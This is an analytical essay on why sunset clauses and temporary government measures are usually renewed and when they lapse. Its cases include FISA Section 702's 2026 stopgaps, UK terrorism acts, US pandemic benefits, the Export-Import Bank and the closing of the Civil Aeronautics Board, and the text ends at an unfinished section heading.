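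Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, report that some experts consider the yearly renewal pro forma. The emergency over Iraq fits that description fairly well. Obama ended the original order's substantive provisions in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and presidents have renewed it every year since. In February 2026 Trump ended certain tariffs he had imposed under several emergencies, including one over trade deficits. A month later he renewed the trade-deficit emergency.

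But most of these emergencies are the legal basis for economic sanctions that are still in use. Hardly anyone in Congress wants to end the emergency over North Korea, because that would remove a legal basis for freezing North Korean assets. Casey and colleagues note that Congress has repeatedly told presidents to use IEEPA, and that until 2023 it had never tried to end an emergency that relied on it. A law that allowed long-term sanctions without an emergency would describe the situation more accurately, but it would also remove the yearly date, which occasionally prompts a president to act.

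### Sixteen sections of the PATRIOT Act

Surveillance powers have been harder to renew, because Congress has to pass a bill. When Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, it set 16 of its surveillance sections to expire at the end of 2005. Legislators couldn't agree on changes in time and passed two short extensions. In March 2006 they made 14 of the 16 permanent.

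The remaining two were the most disputed. One allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a person from phone to phone. The other, section 215, let the FBI demand business records and "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. Congress set a new expiry date for both, and for a 2004 "lone wolf" power to watch foreign terrorism suspects who had no known link to a group. It then extended all three six more times.

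One of those extensions made a large difference. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was using section 215 to collect the phone records of most Americans. The powers were due to expire on June 1, 2015, and supporters of the programme couldn't get the votes to renew it unchanged. The powers lapsed for a day, and Congress then restored them in a law that ended the NSA's bulk collection. Congress might have ended the collection without a deadline, but the deadline meant opponents only had to block a renewal bill.

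All three powers lapsed on March 15, 2020. By May, the House and Senate had each passed a version of a renewal bill, but Trump threatened a veto and House leaders withdrew the final vote. But the law let the FBI keep using the powers in any investigation that had begun before the expiry date, and some counterterrorism and espionage investigations last for many years. For new investigations, the rules on business records reverted to an older, narrower law covering companies such as hotels, airlines and car rental firms.

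By 2020 these powers had also lost much of their value. The NSA had stopped using the phone records programme that replaced bulk collection, and officials told Congress in 2019 that they had never used the lone wolf power. The lapse shows that Congress can let a surveillance power expire, though mainly one that the agencies could manage without.

### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is far more valuable to the agencies. It lets them collect the messages of foreigners abroad with the help of American phone and internet companies. It covers nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), an NPR report. The agencies also collect the messages of Americans in touch with those targets, and can search them without a warrant. The NSA says much of the president's daily intelligence briefing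 draws on the programme (cited in Grayer's *FISA*, 2026).

Congress created section 702 in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, the last time for only two years. It was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Trump asked for an 18-month extension with no changes, but a group of House Republicans wanted a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages, and some Democrats who had supported the programme no longer trusted the administration with it.

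- In mid-April a five-year extension failed in the House. On April 17 Congress extended the programme by ten days, to April 30, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reports.
- On April 29 the House passed a longer renewal with modest reforms, but Republican hardliners had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, which the Senate wouldn't accept.
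- On April 30 Congress extended the programme for 45 days. The House vote was 261 to 111.
- By June 12 a further temporary extension had failed, with opposition from both parties, and the programme was about to expire (Tucker 2026, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*).

Even if the law expired, the collection wouldn't stop at once. A special court approves the government's categories of targets and its procedures for about a year at a time, and an approval that is valid when the law expires remains valid until its own end date. Collection could therefore continue until March 2027, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026).

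A lapse in the law could disrupt the surveillance programme mainly by making companies less willing to cooperate. Some phone carriers warned that they might stop collecting data if the law lapsed, because they could be sued for acting without clear legal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026). The government could go to court to compel them, but a lapse would give their lawyers a new argument.

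The deadline is still useful to the programme's opponents. They have wanted a warrant requirement for almost two decades without getting one, but each expiry forces supporters to negotiate with them. The two-year renewal of 2024 and the stopgaps of 2026 suggest that supporters now find votes harder to get.

### Temporary acts in Britain and Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland's parliament passed the Civil Authorities (Special Powers) Act in April 1922, during the violence that followed the partition of Ireland. It allowed the government to intern people without trial, search homes without a warrant and make further regulations by decree. The Act was to last one year. The parliament renewed it every year until 1928, then for five years, and in 1933 made it permanent, although the worst of the violence had ended about a decade earlier. The British Parliament repealed it in 1973, after imposing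 direct rule on Northern Ireland, and replaced it with another emergency law.

The Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 has a similar history. Parliament passed it eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The home secretary, Roy Jenkins, called its powers "draconian." Police could hold a terrorism suspect for up to seven days without charge, and ministers could ban people from entering or staying in Great Britain. The powers were to last six months unless Parliament renewed them. Parliament approved every renewal and passed new versions of the Act in 1976, 1984 and 1989. In 2000 it passed a permanent law, which replaced the temporary one the following year.

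The British government had a better case for renewal than the Northern Irish one, because the Irish Republican Army kept setting off bombs into the 1990s. For most of its 26 years, the temporary law matched a continuing emergency. But Parliament passed the permanent law two years after the Good Friday Agreement had largely ended the conflict, when a strictly temporary law would have been repealed. Ministers argued that Britain also needed protection from other kinds of terrorism. Parliament did let ministers' power to exclude people from Great Britain lapse in 1998.

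The Coronavirus Act 2020 ended much more cleanly. Most of its temporary powers had a two-year limit, and the House of Commons could vote every six months on whether to keep them. By the government's count, 20 of the 40 temporary provisions that applied across the UK or in England had already ended by early 2022, and 16 more expired on schedule that March. The last four concerned useful changes in public services, such as court hearings by video, and ministers kept them for up to six more months while Parliament replaced them with permanent laws.

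Part of the explanation is that ministers could let the Coronavirus Act expire and still order another lockdown, because they had imposed most of England's lockdown rules under a 1984 public health law that has no end date. The pandemic powers also restricted nearly everyone, including members of Parliament and their constituents, while police used the terrorism powers mostly against Irish people. A power that annoys most people is probably easier to end.

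### Three pandemic benefits

The pandemic benefits in the United States cost far more than any of these powers, and all three of the best known eventually lapsed.

In March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extended help to self-employed people, who normally get none. The $600 supplement lapsed at the end of July, when unemployment was still around 10 percent. Congress revived it at $300 in December and extended it in March 2021, and all the federal programmes ended on September 6, 2021. By then they had cost more than $600 billion, and about half of the states had left some or all of them early. More than seven million people lost all their benefits that day. The economic emergency had eased much more than the medical one, as unemployment had fallen to about 5 percent but the Delta variant was spreading fast.

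In March 2021 Congress expanded the child tax credit for one year. The law raised the credit from $2,000 per child to as much as $3,600, paid half of it in monthly instalments, and for the first time gave the full amount to families too poor to owe income tax. The expansion cost roughly $100 billion. Child poverty, by the government's broader measure, fell to 5.2 percent in 2021, the lowest on record. In December Senator Joe Manchin refused to support a bill to extend the expansion, and Democrats couldn't pass it without him in a Senate split 50–50. Child poverty rose to 12.4 percent in 2022, though other pandemic aid ended around the same time and explains part of the rise.

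The same 2021 law increased subsidies for people who buy health insurance through the government's marketplaces. Congress set the increase to last two years, then extended it in August 2022 until the end of 2025. A permanent extension would have cost about $35 billion a year. Democrats refused to fund the government without one, which led to a 43-day shutdown in the autumn of 2025. The shutdown ended without an extension, and the higher subsidies lapsed on December 31.

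### Do costly benefits lapse more often than cheap powers?

In these cases, they do. "Cheap" here means cheap for the government's budget, since sanctions cost companies money and surveillance costs people their privacy.

| Measure | Budget cost | First end date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Powers Act, Northern Ireland | Low | 1923 | Permanent in 1933, repealed in 1973 |
| Prevention of Terrorism Act, UK | Low | 1975 | Renewed until a permanent law replaced it |
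| 16 PATRIOT Act sections | Low | End of 2005 | 14 made permanent; 2 lapsed in 2020 |
| Section 702 | Low | End of 2012 | Renewed repeatedly; about to expire in June 2026 |
| Coronavirus Act powers, UK | Mostly low | March 2022 | 36 of 40 gone by then |
| $600 unemployment supplement | High | July 2020 | Lapsed, revived at $300, ended in September 2021 |
| Expanded child tax credit | High | End of 2021 | Lapsed on time |
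| Enhanced health subsidies | High | End of 2022 | Extended once, lapsed at the end of 2025 |
| Individual tax cuts of 2017 | Very high | End of 2025 | Mostly made permanent in 2025 |

The tax cuts in the last row are the biggest problem for this hypothesis. Republicans passed them in 2017 with an end date of December 31, 2025, and in July 2025 made most of them permanent at a cost of trillions of dollars over ten years. Most of the tax cuts that George W. Bush signed in 2001 also became permanent after their original end date. The 2025 law made the ordinary child tax credit permanent at $2,200, although the pandemic expansion of the credit had expired on schedule. Senate Republicans made the vote easier by measuring the cost against existing policy, so continuing a tax cut counted as free.

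Inexpensive measures also lapse. The law that provided for independent counsels to investigate senior officials expired in 1999 after both parties had suffered from it. A federal programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in July 2023 because one senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate, although the House had just voted 409 to 1 to extend it.

Who renews a measure may also explain much of the apparent effect of cost. A president can renew a national emergency alone, while all the American benefits in the table needed a new law. The difference is smaller when comparing only American measures that needed a bill. Congress made 14 of the 16 PATRIOT Act sections permanent, but it let the other two lapse and nearly let section 702 lapse, which intelligence officials consider vital. Cost probably still raises the risk of a lapse, since a costly benefit needs new money as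 well as votes. But these are famous cases rather than a sample, and choosing a few different ones could change the result.

Whether a programme ends may depend more on whether the need for it ends than on its cost. New Deal relief bodies also spent heavily, and most closed once mass unemployment ended. The pandemic unemployment benefits fit that pattern, but the child credit and health subsidies don't, because child poverty and expensive health insurance predated the pandemic and remained after it. Both benefits came from the same 2021 law and needed Manchin's vote to continue. He refused it for the child credit in December 2021 and gave it for the health subsidies eight months later.

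## Why are deadlines so often extended?

One senator's vote ended the expanded child credit and preserved the health subsidies, but deadlines are extended so often that individual choices can't be the whole explanation. The most convincing general reason is that whoever closes a body faces the consequences at once, while the drawbacks of keeping it emerge slowly and often fall on others. Some bodies also deserve another term, and lobbying, campaign contributions and legislative bargaining can favour renewal, though the evidence for these three influences is weaker than people often assume.

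### Who turns up at the hearing

When a public body closes, a few people may lose a lot while many others gain a little. A profession that likes its licensing board will send a lobbyist to the hearing, but a customer who might save a few dollars a year probably doesn't know that the board exists. *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) applies this argument to laws with an end date, and cites psychological research suggesting that people fight harder to keep a benefit than others fight for an equal gain. This fits the state sunset hearings, where a third of officials heard only from licensed professionals.

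If this were the main reason for renewals, we would expect programmes with a few intensely interested beneficiaries to last longest. But in *The Lifespan of a Tax Break*, Haselswerdt (2014) found that, among federal tax breaks created between 1974 and 2003, Congress was more likely to eliminate narrowly targeted ones than those that benefited the general public. The study covers eliminations in general rather than decisions at an end date, so it isn't a direct test, but it suggests that a large number of beneficiaries can protect a programme better than a small, well-organized group.

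Organized groups also sometimes want a law to end. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, then let the ban lapse despite proposals to make it permanent (Gersen 2007, *Temporary Legislation*). The well-organized gun lobby opposed the ban, while most of the ban's supporters were not organized. Organization may help explain which side wins, but it leads to an extension only when the organized side wants one.

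### Do legislators profit from renewals?

Legislators may like to set deadlines and then extend them, because each expiry brings the lobbyists back. Kysar argues that this happens with the "tax extenders," temporary tax breaks that Congress has repeatedly renewed. The beneficiaries offer legislators contributions, votes and other favours. Legal limits on contributions strengthen the incentive, since a donor can't pay for a permanent law all at once but can give again at every renewal.

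Her most vivid evidence is anecdotal. One lobbyist said that a temporary tax break guarantees a client who will "help pay the mortgage." When a staff member asked a member of Congress why the extenders weren't permanent, the member replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" In his 2011 budget, Barack Obama proposed making the research tax credit permanent, after nearly three decades of renewals. Senate Republicans wrote to him asking that it be extended and improved instead. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, also argues that uncertainty about renewal helps legislators extract rents from lobbyists.

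George Yin, a tax law scholar, objects that legislators can also threaten to repeal a permanent law or seek contributions in return for other legislation. Kysar replies that expiry is a more credible threat because it happens without any action, while repeal requires a new law. She also doubts that most legislators have many constituent groups willing to pay heavily for other laws. But Gersen points out that a rational group should pay less for a two-year benefit than for a permanent one, so repeated payments needn't add up to more than a single large one.

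Checking whether contributions rise as an expiry date approaches would be a better test, but Kysar doesn't measure this. In December 2015, Congress made the research credit and several other temporary tax breaks permanent, which is hard to explain if legislators had kept them temporary mainly to collect contributions.

Budget rules are another explanation. A tax break that expires in two years has a lower official cost than a permanent one, so it is easier to pass. Congress's tax staff listed fewer than two dozen expiring provisions in the early 1990s and 251 in 2010. Kysar distinguishes measures that Congress meant to be temporary from those it always planned to renew and gave an end date only for budget reasons. When Congress extends the second kind, it is following its original plan.

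### Bargaining with the governor

Baugus and Bose expected to find that legislators used state sunset reviews mainly to collect favours. They looked for two indirect signs of this in 25 states: a deciding committee more partisan than the whole legislature, and the involvement of legislative leaders. Five states showed the first sign, four showed the second, and only Alabama showed both. Baugus and Bose judged the evidence weak or nonexistent in many states, and doubted that anyone would create a board just to collect favours once a decade.

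These signs are rather crude, since a balanced committee can still attract donations. Baugus and Bose also offer a plausible alternative explanation, that sunset review gives legislators power over the governor. Once a legislature creates an agency, the governor runs it, and the agency tends to drift towards the governor's preferences. Legislators could threaten the budget, but most agencies sit inside larger departments, and few people would believe a threat to defund a whole department over one board. An agency with an end date needs legislators' votes to continue. Carl Parker, a Texas state senator, said that a legislator otherwise had little chance of getting answers about how an agency worked.

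On this account, legislators usually renew an agency because they want it to keep operating and make concessions. They need to close one only occasionally to keep the threat of closure believable. Texas let its dental board lapse in the 1990s after the board failed to reach a compromise that legislators wanted. The closure didn't last, and the board was up for review again in 2016–17.

The theory does not easily explain which states gave up on sunset review. Baugus and Bose think part-time legislatures have the most to gain from it, because they struggle most to supervise a full-time governor. Yet Kearney found that most states that abandoned it had part-time legislatures. These legislatures may have wanted the bargaining power but lacked the staff to use it.

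### The Texas special session of 2017

A sunset bill attracts legislators with other demands because it is far more likely to pass than an ordinary bill. Mulverhill (2017), in *The Texas Sunset Review Process*, reports that the legislature enacts about 80 percent of the sunset commission's recommendations, while about 20 percent of bills generally pass.

In the spring of 2017, Texas legislators failed to renew the Medical Board, which licenses doctors, and four boards that license mental health professionals. Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor, wanted the House to pass a bill limiting property tax increases and another restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. He threatened to force a special session if it didn't, which he could do because the sunset legislation was unfinished. Governor Greg Abbott called the session for July. He put the boards first on the agenda but planned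 to add 19 other subjects, including both of Patrick's demands.

The legislature extended the five boards until 2019. The need to renew them had gotten Patrick's two bills a second hearing, but neither passed. Lawmakers had also used a special session in 2009 to keep the Texas Department of Transportation open after its sunset bill failed.

The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, argues that interest groups use these "must pass" bills to expand government. It wants ordinary legislative committees to handle policy changes so that the sunset commission can focus on abolishing agencies. This would make renewal bills less useful for advancing other demands, but legislators would also lose much of what they now gain from a review.

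Unrelated demands can also block a renewal, as the ban on a digital currency nearly did for the surveillance programme in 2026. They probably do more to explain why legislators pass short extensions, which keep the body open and postpone the argument.

### A body that loses money can still win renewal

An immediate closing cost can keep a bad body open, as a simple model shows. Suppose a legislature must decide whether to renew a body for *T* years. Let *b* be the body's yearly value minus its yearly cost, compared with what would follow if it closed. Closing it costs *K*, a one-time sum for severance pay, broken contracts, moving records and disruption to the people who use it.

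If the legislators expect somebody else to handle the next decision, they will treat *K* as a cost they have avoided. Spread over the renewal period, that saving is worth *K*/*T* a year. They renew when:

b + K/T > 0

If a body loses $2 million a year and would cost $15 million to close, renewing it for five years costs $10 million, which is less than closing it, so the legislature renews it. Five years later it faces the same choice and renews the body again. After four renewals the body will have lost $40 million, and closing it will still cost $15 million.

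| Body, with amounts in $ millions | b | K | T | b + K/T | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses money, five-year renewal | −2 | 15 | 5 | +1 | Renew |
| Same body, ten-year renewal | −2 | 15 | 10 | −0.5 | Close |
| Loses more, five-year renewal | −4 | 15 | 5 | −1 | Close |
| Loses more, but others depend on it | −4 | 25 | 5 | +1 | Renew |

A more patient legislature would recognize that renewal only postpones the closing cost. At an interest rate of 3 percent, postponing a $15 million cost saves only $450,000 a year. The legislature would renew a body that lost less than that each year but close one that lost $2 million.

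The model may also explain why extensions are often short. The shorter the renewal, the larger the avoided closing cost looks per year. Even the body that loses $4 million a year would get a three-year renewal, because the $15 million avoided comes to $5 million a year over three years. As long as closing costs something, an impatient legislature can always find an extension short enough to seem worthwhile.

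The last row of the table shows how a failing body can protect itself. Suppose it persuades other agencies to keep their records in its database, and replacing the database would cost them $10 million. The cost of closing the body rises from $15 million to $25 million, so the legislature renews a body that it would otherwise have closed, even though the body is no more useful than before. The body need not have planned this, since the other agencies may have just found the database convenient.

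But dependence can also be a sign of value. People rely on UNRWA's schools and clinics because they need them, and that benefit belongs in *b* as well as in the cost of closing. Dependence is suspicious when people could easily have obtained the service elsewhere before they committed to it.

Carpenter and Lewis found fewer closures when deficits were large, which is some evidence that closing costs matter. But Congress dismantled the Bureau of Mines within three months in 1995, and it let millions of people lose their pandemic unemployment benefits on a single day. Closing costs seem to delay an ending only when the people who decide have to bear them, or at least fear being blamed for them.

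### What the law goes back to

When a temporary law lapses, the older law underneath it usually returns, which also affects whether legislators extend the deadline. In the model in the article *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy, whatever they think of the temporary one.

Kysar gives an example based on the American estate tax, which Congress had repealed for 2010 only. If the repeal expired, the tax would again apply to estates above $1 million. In the example, most members would prefer a threshold of $3.5 million but can't get such a bill through. They might well extend the full repeal, because they like the $1 million threshold even less. An observer who counted only the votes would overestimate how many members wanted no estate tax.

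This explanation works better for laws than for organizations, because when a temporary commission closes, there may be no older commission to return. The explanation still matters for regulators, because closing one could leave its industry with no rules, or with rules that nobody enforces.

### Critics who wait for the date

An end date can also weaken opposition in the years before it. If a law will end on its own in three years, its opponents have little reason to use money and political favours to repeal it after two. Gersen expects this effect to be strongest for short terms, because groups will treat a law with ten years left much like a permanent one. Meanwhile, the people who run a temporary body can build a staff and gain supporters, and its critics may have moved on by the time the end date arrives.

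The same reasoning can also lead to the opposite result. Critics who wait save their effort for when it is easiest to win, since they then only need to block a bill. Opponents of the NSA's phone records programme did this in 2015. The New Deal bodies with a sunset clause also seem to have closed somewhat sooner than the others, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency for critics to give up.

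### After the polio vaccine

Some organizations outlive their first task by finding another. Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later called the March of Dimes, in 1938 to fight polio. In 1955 a large trial it had funded showed that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked. The foundation still had a national network of volunteers and a famous fundraising campaign, and in 1958 it turned to birth defects and other diseases.

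Before the change, the sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers for his book *The Volunteers* (1957). Many of them already saw the foundation as more than a campaign against one disease. They thought a new cause was a reason to use an organization that worked, and that disbanding it would be wasteful. Their argument is reasonable, and babies have presumably benefited from the decision.

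But the March of Dimes had no end date, and it could choose a new cause without asking a legislature. Public bodies have less freedom, and changing purpose may even threaten their survival. *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) followed 142 independent US federal agencies from 1933 to 2011, 74 of which ended. It used the official government directory to record every purpose added to or removed from an agency's mission statement. Forty-two agencies never changed their mission, while 13 changed it at least 20 times.

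Agencies that changed their mission in the year or two before Congress changed the law governing them were more likely to end. Agencies that responded to a change in the law did better. Boin and colleagues conclude that following the legislature's lead is the best survival strategy. In their earlier work on the New Deal, they had thought the capacity to adapt was as important as clever design.

This doesn't prove that a new mission causes an agency's closure, since an agency may rewrite its mission because it is already in danger. Still, the finding seriously weakens the idea that public bodies usually survive by inventing new work for themselves. When a temporary body does get a new task, the principal has often assigned it, as the Security Council did for UNIFIL in 2006.

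### What a second vote can buy

Renewal isn't necessarily a failure, even when it happens nearly every time. Gersen defends temporary laws as a form of "staged decisionmaking," in which legislators decide once with poor information and again when they know more. Investors in new companies similarly release money in stages and keep the option to stop. Gersen thinks the method is most useful for new risks, because a frightening event can lead people to overestimate the danger, and a second vote comes after some of the fear has passed.

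The US Constitution lets Congress fund the army for no more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton didn't expect Congress to abolish the army every two years, but he defended the limit because it would force legislators to vote on the army regularly, in front of their constituents, and give the opposition a chance to raise the alarm.

Reviews can save more than they cost even if most bodies pass them. If each review costs $100,000 and one in twenty leads to a closure, each closure takes $2 million of reviews on average, including the nineteen that end in renewal. The reviews are worthwhile as long as an average closure saves more than that.

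Kysar is less optimistic about what legislators learn. They may ignore new evidence because lobbyists press them or they have already made up their minds. A temporary measure can also produce misleading evidence. If a tax cut might expire next year, companies will rush to use it, and legislators may then overestimate how much a permanent cut would achieve.

She also points out that Congress can change a permanent law whenever it learns something new. In her example, a 1993 law barred foreigners with HIV from entering the United States, and Congress amended it in 2008 after scientific opinion had shifted. But that took fifteen years, and a six-year sunset clause would have forced two votes in that time, so the example supports Gersen's case about as much as hers.

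The Export-Import Bank helps foreign buyers finance American exports. Its charter lapsed in mid-2015 because Congress didn't vote to renew it, and the bank couldn't make new loans for about five months. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Ex-Im Bank Reauthorization* credits the renewal requirement with giving Congress regular chances to reform an agency it would otherwise rarely notice. The institute campaigns for smaller government, but its point holds for the bank's supporters too, since Congress revived the bank that December and later renewed it for another seven years.

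### How to recognize a considered renewal

Gersen admits that his defence fails if legislators barely look at a measure because it is temporary. Time pressure makes this more likely. In a study that Kysar cites, reviews of expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of 56 percent of congressional committee chairs. A chair with a dozen expiring programmes and a few weeks left may renew them all to clear the calendar.

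The number of hours spent on a review is the simplest evidence of how seriously it was done, and can at least expose the worst cases. Nobody can seriously judge an agency in less than a minute, as Alabama's legislators tried to do in 1977. But long debates can mislead, since Kysar warns that intense attention may come from lobbying rather than new information.

Amendments are better evidence of a close review, especially if they follow from the reviewers' findings. Baugus and Bose give a small, unscientific sample of 15 outcomes from several states. Legislators renewed five boards or laws without significant changes and seven with significant changes or recommendations, abolished two, and put off a decision on one. Maryland renewed its Office of Cemetery Oversight with 19 changes or recommendations, which suggests that someone had examined it closely. It renewed its Horse Industry Board without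 a full review. Skipping the review may have been sensible for a small board with no obvious problems, but it gave legislators little chance to find less obvious ones.

Renewing a body unchanged can still be a considered decision if the reviewers gathered evidence, seriously considered closing it and found that it worked well. To judge this, it helps to know whether legislators read an independent evaluation before they voted, and whether they explained any decision to reject its advice.

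If legislators use what they learn from evaluations, bodies with poor ones should close more often than others, or at least get shorter renewals and more changes. The best way to check is to compare many bodies. James and colleagues found no link between bad results and closure among British executive agencies. A similar study of sunset reviews would need the evaluations of the bodies that survived as well as those that closed.

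## What makes some deadlines hold?

Deadlines seem to hold best when they cut off several of the things that keep a body running. To close, a body has to lose its legal authority, money, and staff. Someone must sell or take over its property and contracts, and either take over its unfinished duties or decide to drop them. Many end dates affect only one of these, and the body carries on with the others.

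### Money that flows after the date

Expiration dates on spending authorizations in the United States are the clearest example of deadlines that have almost no effect. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counted 1,447 authorizations that had expired before fiscal year 2026 began and another 308 due to expire before it ended. Congress still provided $494 billion that year for 512 of the 1,447.

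Usually only Congress's guidance on how much to spend on a programme expires, while the law that created the programme stays in force. House and Senate rules can block spending that lacks a current authorization, but Congress has often waived those rules.

| Fiscal year | Expired authorizations | Number that still received money | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,118 | not given | $461 billion |
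| 2024 | not given | 491 | $516 billion |
| 2025 | not given | about 457 | nearly $500 billion |
| 2026 | 1,447 | 512 | $494 billion |

The 2022 figures come from ExecutiveGov, which also reported that about 44 percent of the authorizations had expired more than ten years earlier. The National Taxpayers Union's *Zombie Programs and a $500 Billion Oversight Failure* gives the 2024 figures. The number of expired authorizations grew by 29 percent in four years, but the money attached to them grew by only 7 percent, before adjusting for inflation.

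Most of that money goes to a few large programmes. In 2025, 23 laws accounted for $450 billion of the total, according to the National Taxpayers Union. The largest programme is veterans' health care, whose authorization expired in 1998, but hardly anyone in Congress wants to close the veterans' hospitals.

The Congressional Budget Office found no 2026 money for the other 935 expired authorizations. Some of those programmes have presumably ended, though the office warns that they may have money available that it didn't identify. The published totals can't show how many stopped because of the expiration date.

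An expiry date can stop spending if the law applies it to the money itself. Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017 to pay for new computer systems across the government, and gave the fund its own expiry date. When that date passed on December 12, 2025, nearly $200 million was frozen, according to FedScoop's *Congress tees up spending package to extend TMF authorization through September*. The fund had support from both parties and its renewal needed no new money, but separate renewal bills had failed in three successive Congresses. In January 2026, legislators put a short extension into a large spending bill. This date was far more effective than most of the 1,447, but it stopped a programme few people had decided to stop.

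### The Export-Import Bank without a charter, and without a board

The Export-Import Bank's 2015 lapse took away legal authority instead of money. The bank could make no new loans, but it could still manage the old ones. Collecting payments and dealing with defaults required staff, offices and records, which were most of what the bank needed to reopen when Congress revived it in December. *Support for the Export-Import Bank*, a letter to Congress from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, calls the bank "completely inoperative" during the lapse, which isn't quite right.

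The bank had too few board members to make large decisions for nearly four years, a period that overlapped with the five-month lapse, according to CSIS's *Energy Considerations for EXIM Reauthorization*. Congress had restored the bank's authority, but the Senate had not confirmed enough board members to approve deals above roughly $10 million, as Bureaucracy Times' *Born to Finance the Soviets, Built to Fight China* (2026) explains. A 2024 Stanford study found that the global sales of companies that relied on the bank fell by 18 percent between 2015 and 2019. If the bank's troubles caused that fall, the empty seats probably contributed more than the expired charter.

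The US Export-Import Bank's current authority expires on December 31, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank* (2026). Congress had not renewed it as of December 1, according to The National's *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (2026). A Senate bill from February would extend the bank to 2036, but BillTrack50's *Export-Import Bank Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) shows no progress beyond committee. House members have discussed other extension lengths and changes to the bank's powers.

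If the date passes without a renewal, the same limits will apply again, though the bank could also prepare an orderly liquidation, Legis1 reports. Liquidation would take many years. At the end of fiscal year 2025 the bank was exposed to $34.8 billion in loans, guarantees and insurance, and it has since committed $10 billion to a national stockpile of critical minerals. Renewal seems more likely than closure because the White House is relying on the bank for the stockpile. A lapse of a few weeks would mostly delay new deals, as the 2015 lapse did.

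### The Civil Aeronautics Board, 1978 to 1985

Congress went much further with the Civil Aeronautics Board. From 1938 the Board decided which airlines could fly which domestic routes and what fares they could charge. By the late 1970s many economists, and politicians in both parties, believed that this kept fares high. The Board's own chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, agreed with them. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 removed its powers in stages, which GAO's *Civil Aeronautics Board Should Expand Its Sunset Planning* (1980) sets out:

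1. On December 31, 1981, most of its authority over domestic routes would expire.
2. On January 1, 1983, its authority over domestic fares would expire.
3. On January 1, 1985, the Board would close unless Congress decided otherwise. The Department of Transportation would take over its subsidies for flights to small towns and its authority over international air travel.

This timetable spread the burden of closing over six years, which, under the renewal model, should have made an extension less tempting. The Board had 850 employees in 1978 and about 325 in December 1984, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Airline deregulation is sending CAB, the US regulator, to the scrap heap*. By then, airlines that missed the old system had little reason to save the Board, because the Board could no longer set fares or protect routes from competitors.

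The minor duties were harder to end. The Board administered parts of laws that had little to do with aviation, including rules on airline credit cards and on credit for political candidates. The 1978 Act didn't mention these duties, and GAO pointed out that naming another agency to take them over wouldn't always work. For example, the law barred the Federal Trade Commission, the obvious agency for consumer protection, from regulating airlines.

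The timetable also put compensation for bumped passengers at risk. Airlines had to file their rules for passengers with the Board, including what they paid people they bumped from full flights. The Board's power to require these filings ended in 1983, two years before the Board did. Unless the Board rewrote the compensation rule as a regulation, passengers would lose it even though nobody had decided to end it.

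The Board had set up six task forces in October 1979, five to transfer functions and one to end the work on fares and routes. GAO found the task forces were mostly counting jobs and matching people to new agencies. The consumer protection group wasn't working out which of its duties should continue or who should take them over.

In 1981 the Board and the Department of Transportation each proposed a bill that would have settled these matters and closed the Board early. Congress passed neither, so the Board stayed open until its original closing date. Moving a deadline earlier takes a new law, just as postponing it does.

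GAO's *Legislation Needed To Clarify Future Of Consumer Protection And Federal Preemption* (1984) found that in June 1984, less than seven months before the Civil Aeronautics Board was due to close, the future of its consumer protections was still unsettled. Some protections would lapse, and others might remain in law with no agency able to enforce them. The Board was still receiving more than 8,000 complaints a year about lost baggage, refunds, smoking and other matters. It wanted one agency to take over its continuing duties, the Department of Transportation wanted to divide them among several, and the Federal Trade Commission had taken no position. None of the three had analysed which rules a deregulated industry still needed.

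Congress finally acted on October 4, 1984. Its *Civil Aeronautics Board Sunset Act of 1984* moved nearly all of the Board's remaining duties to the Department of Transportation, including those under the Animal Welfare Act. Staff, property, contracts, records and unspent money went with the duties they supported, and the department could spend the money only on its original purpose. If the agencies disagreed about who should get what, the White House budget director would decide.

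The deadline worked well here because the Board would close whether or not Congress passed the 1984 bill to transfer the Board's duties. That bill was urgent because its failure would have harmed passengers, but blocking it would not have saved the Board. In Texas, by contrast, legislators can use an agency's renewal bill to advance other demands.

United Airlines wanted Congress to divide the remaining duties between the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. Its spokesman warned that re-regulating the industry would be easier if one agency held them all. His point applies to other agencies too. The more of an agency's work a single successor inherits, the easier it would be to bring the old agency back.

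The Board closed on January 1, 1985. Time described a party at the Washington Hilton where hundreds of the Board's past and present employees celebrated its abolition. The Department of Transportation took over consumer complaints and international routes, but the Board's main work, setting domestic fares and awarding domestic routes, stopped. The department also took over the Board's power to approve airline mergers, which was due to end on January 1, 1989, and ended on time.

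A few traces of the Board outlasted it. In 1978 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates air safety, wrote an "interim" rule to deal with deregulation and the Board's coming end. FAA's *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 38 Certification and Operating Requirements* (1985) extended that rule three days after the Board closed. The government didn't mark one of the Board's schedules for disposing of records as obsolete until 2021, according to the National Archives' *Federal Agency Ceased Operations* (2021).

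### The Resolution Trust Corporation closes a year early

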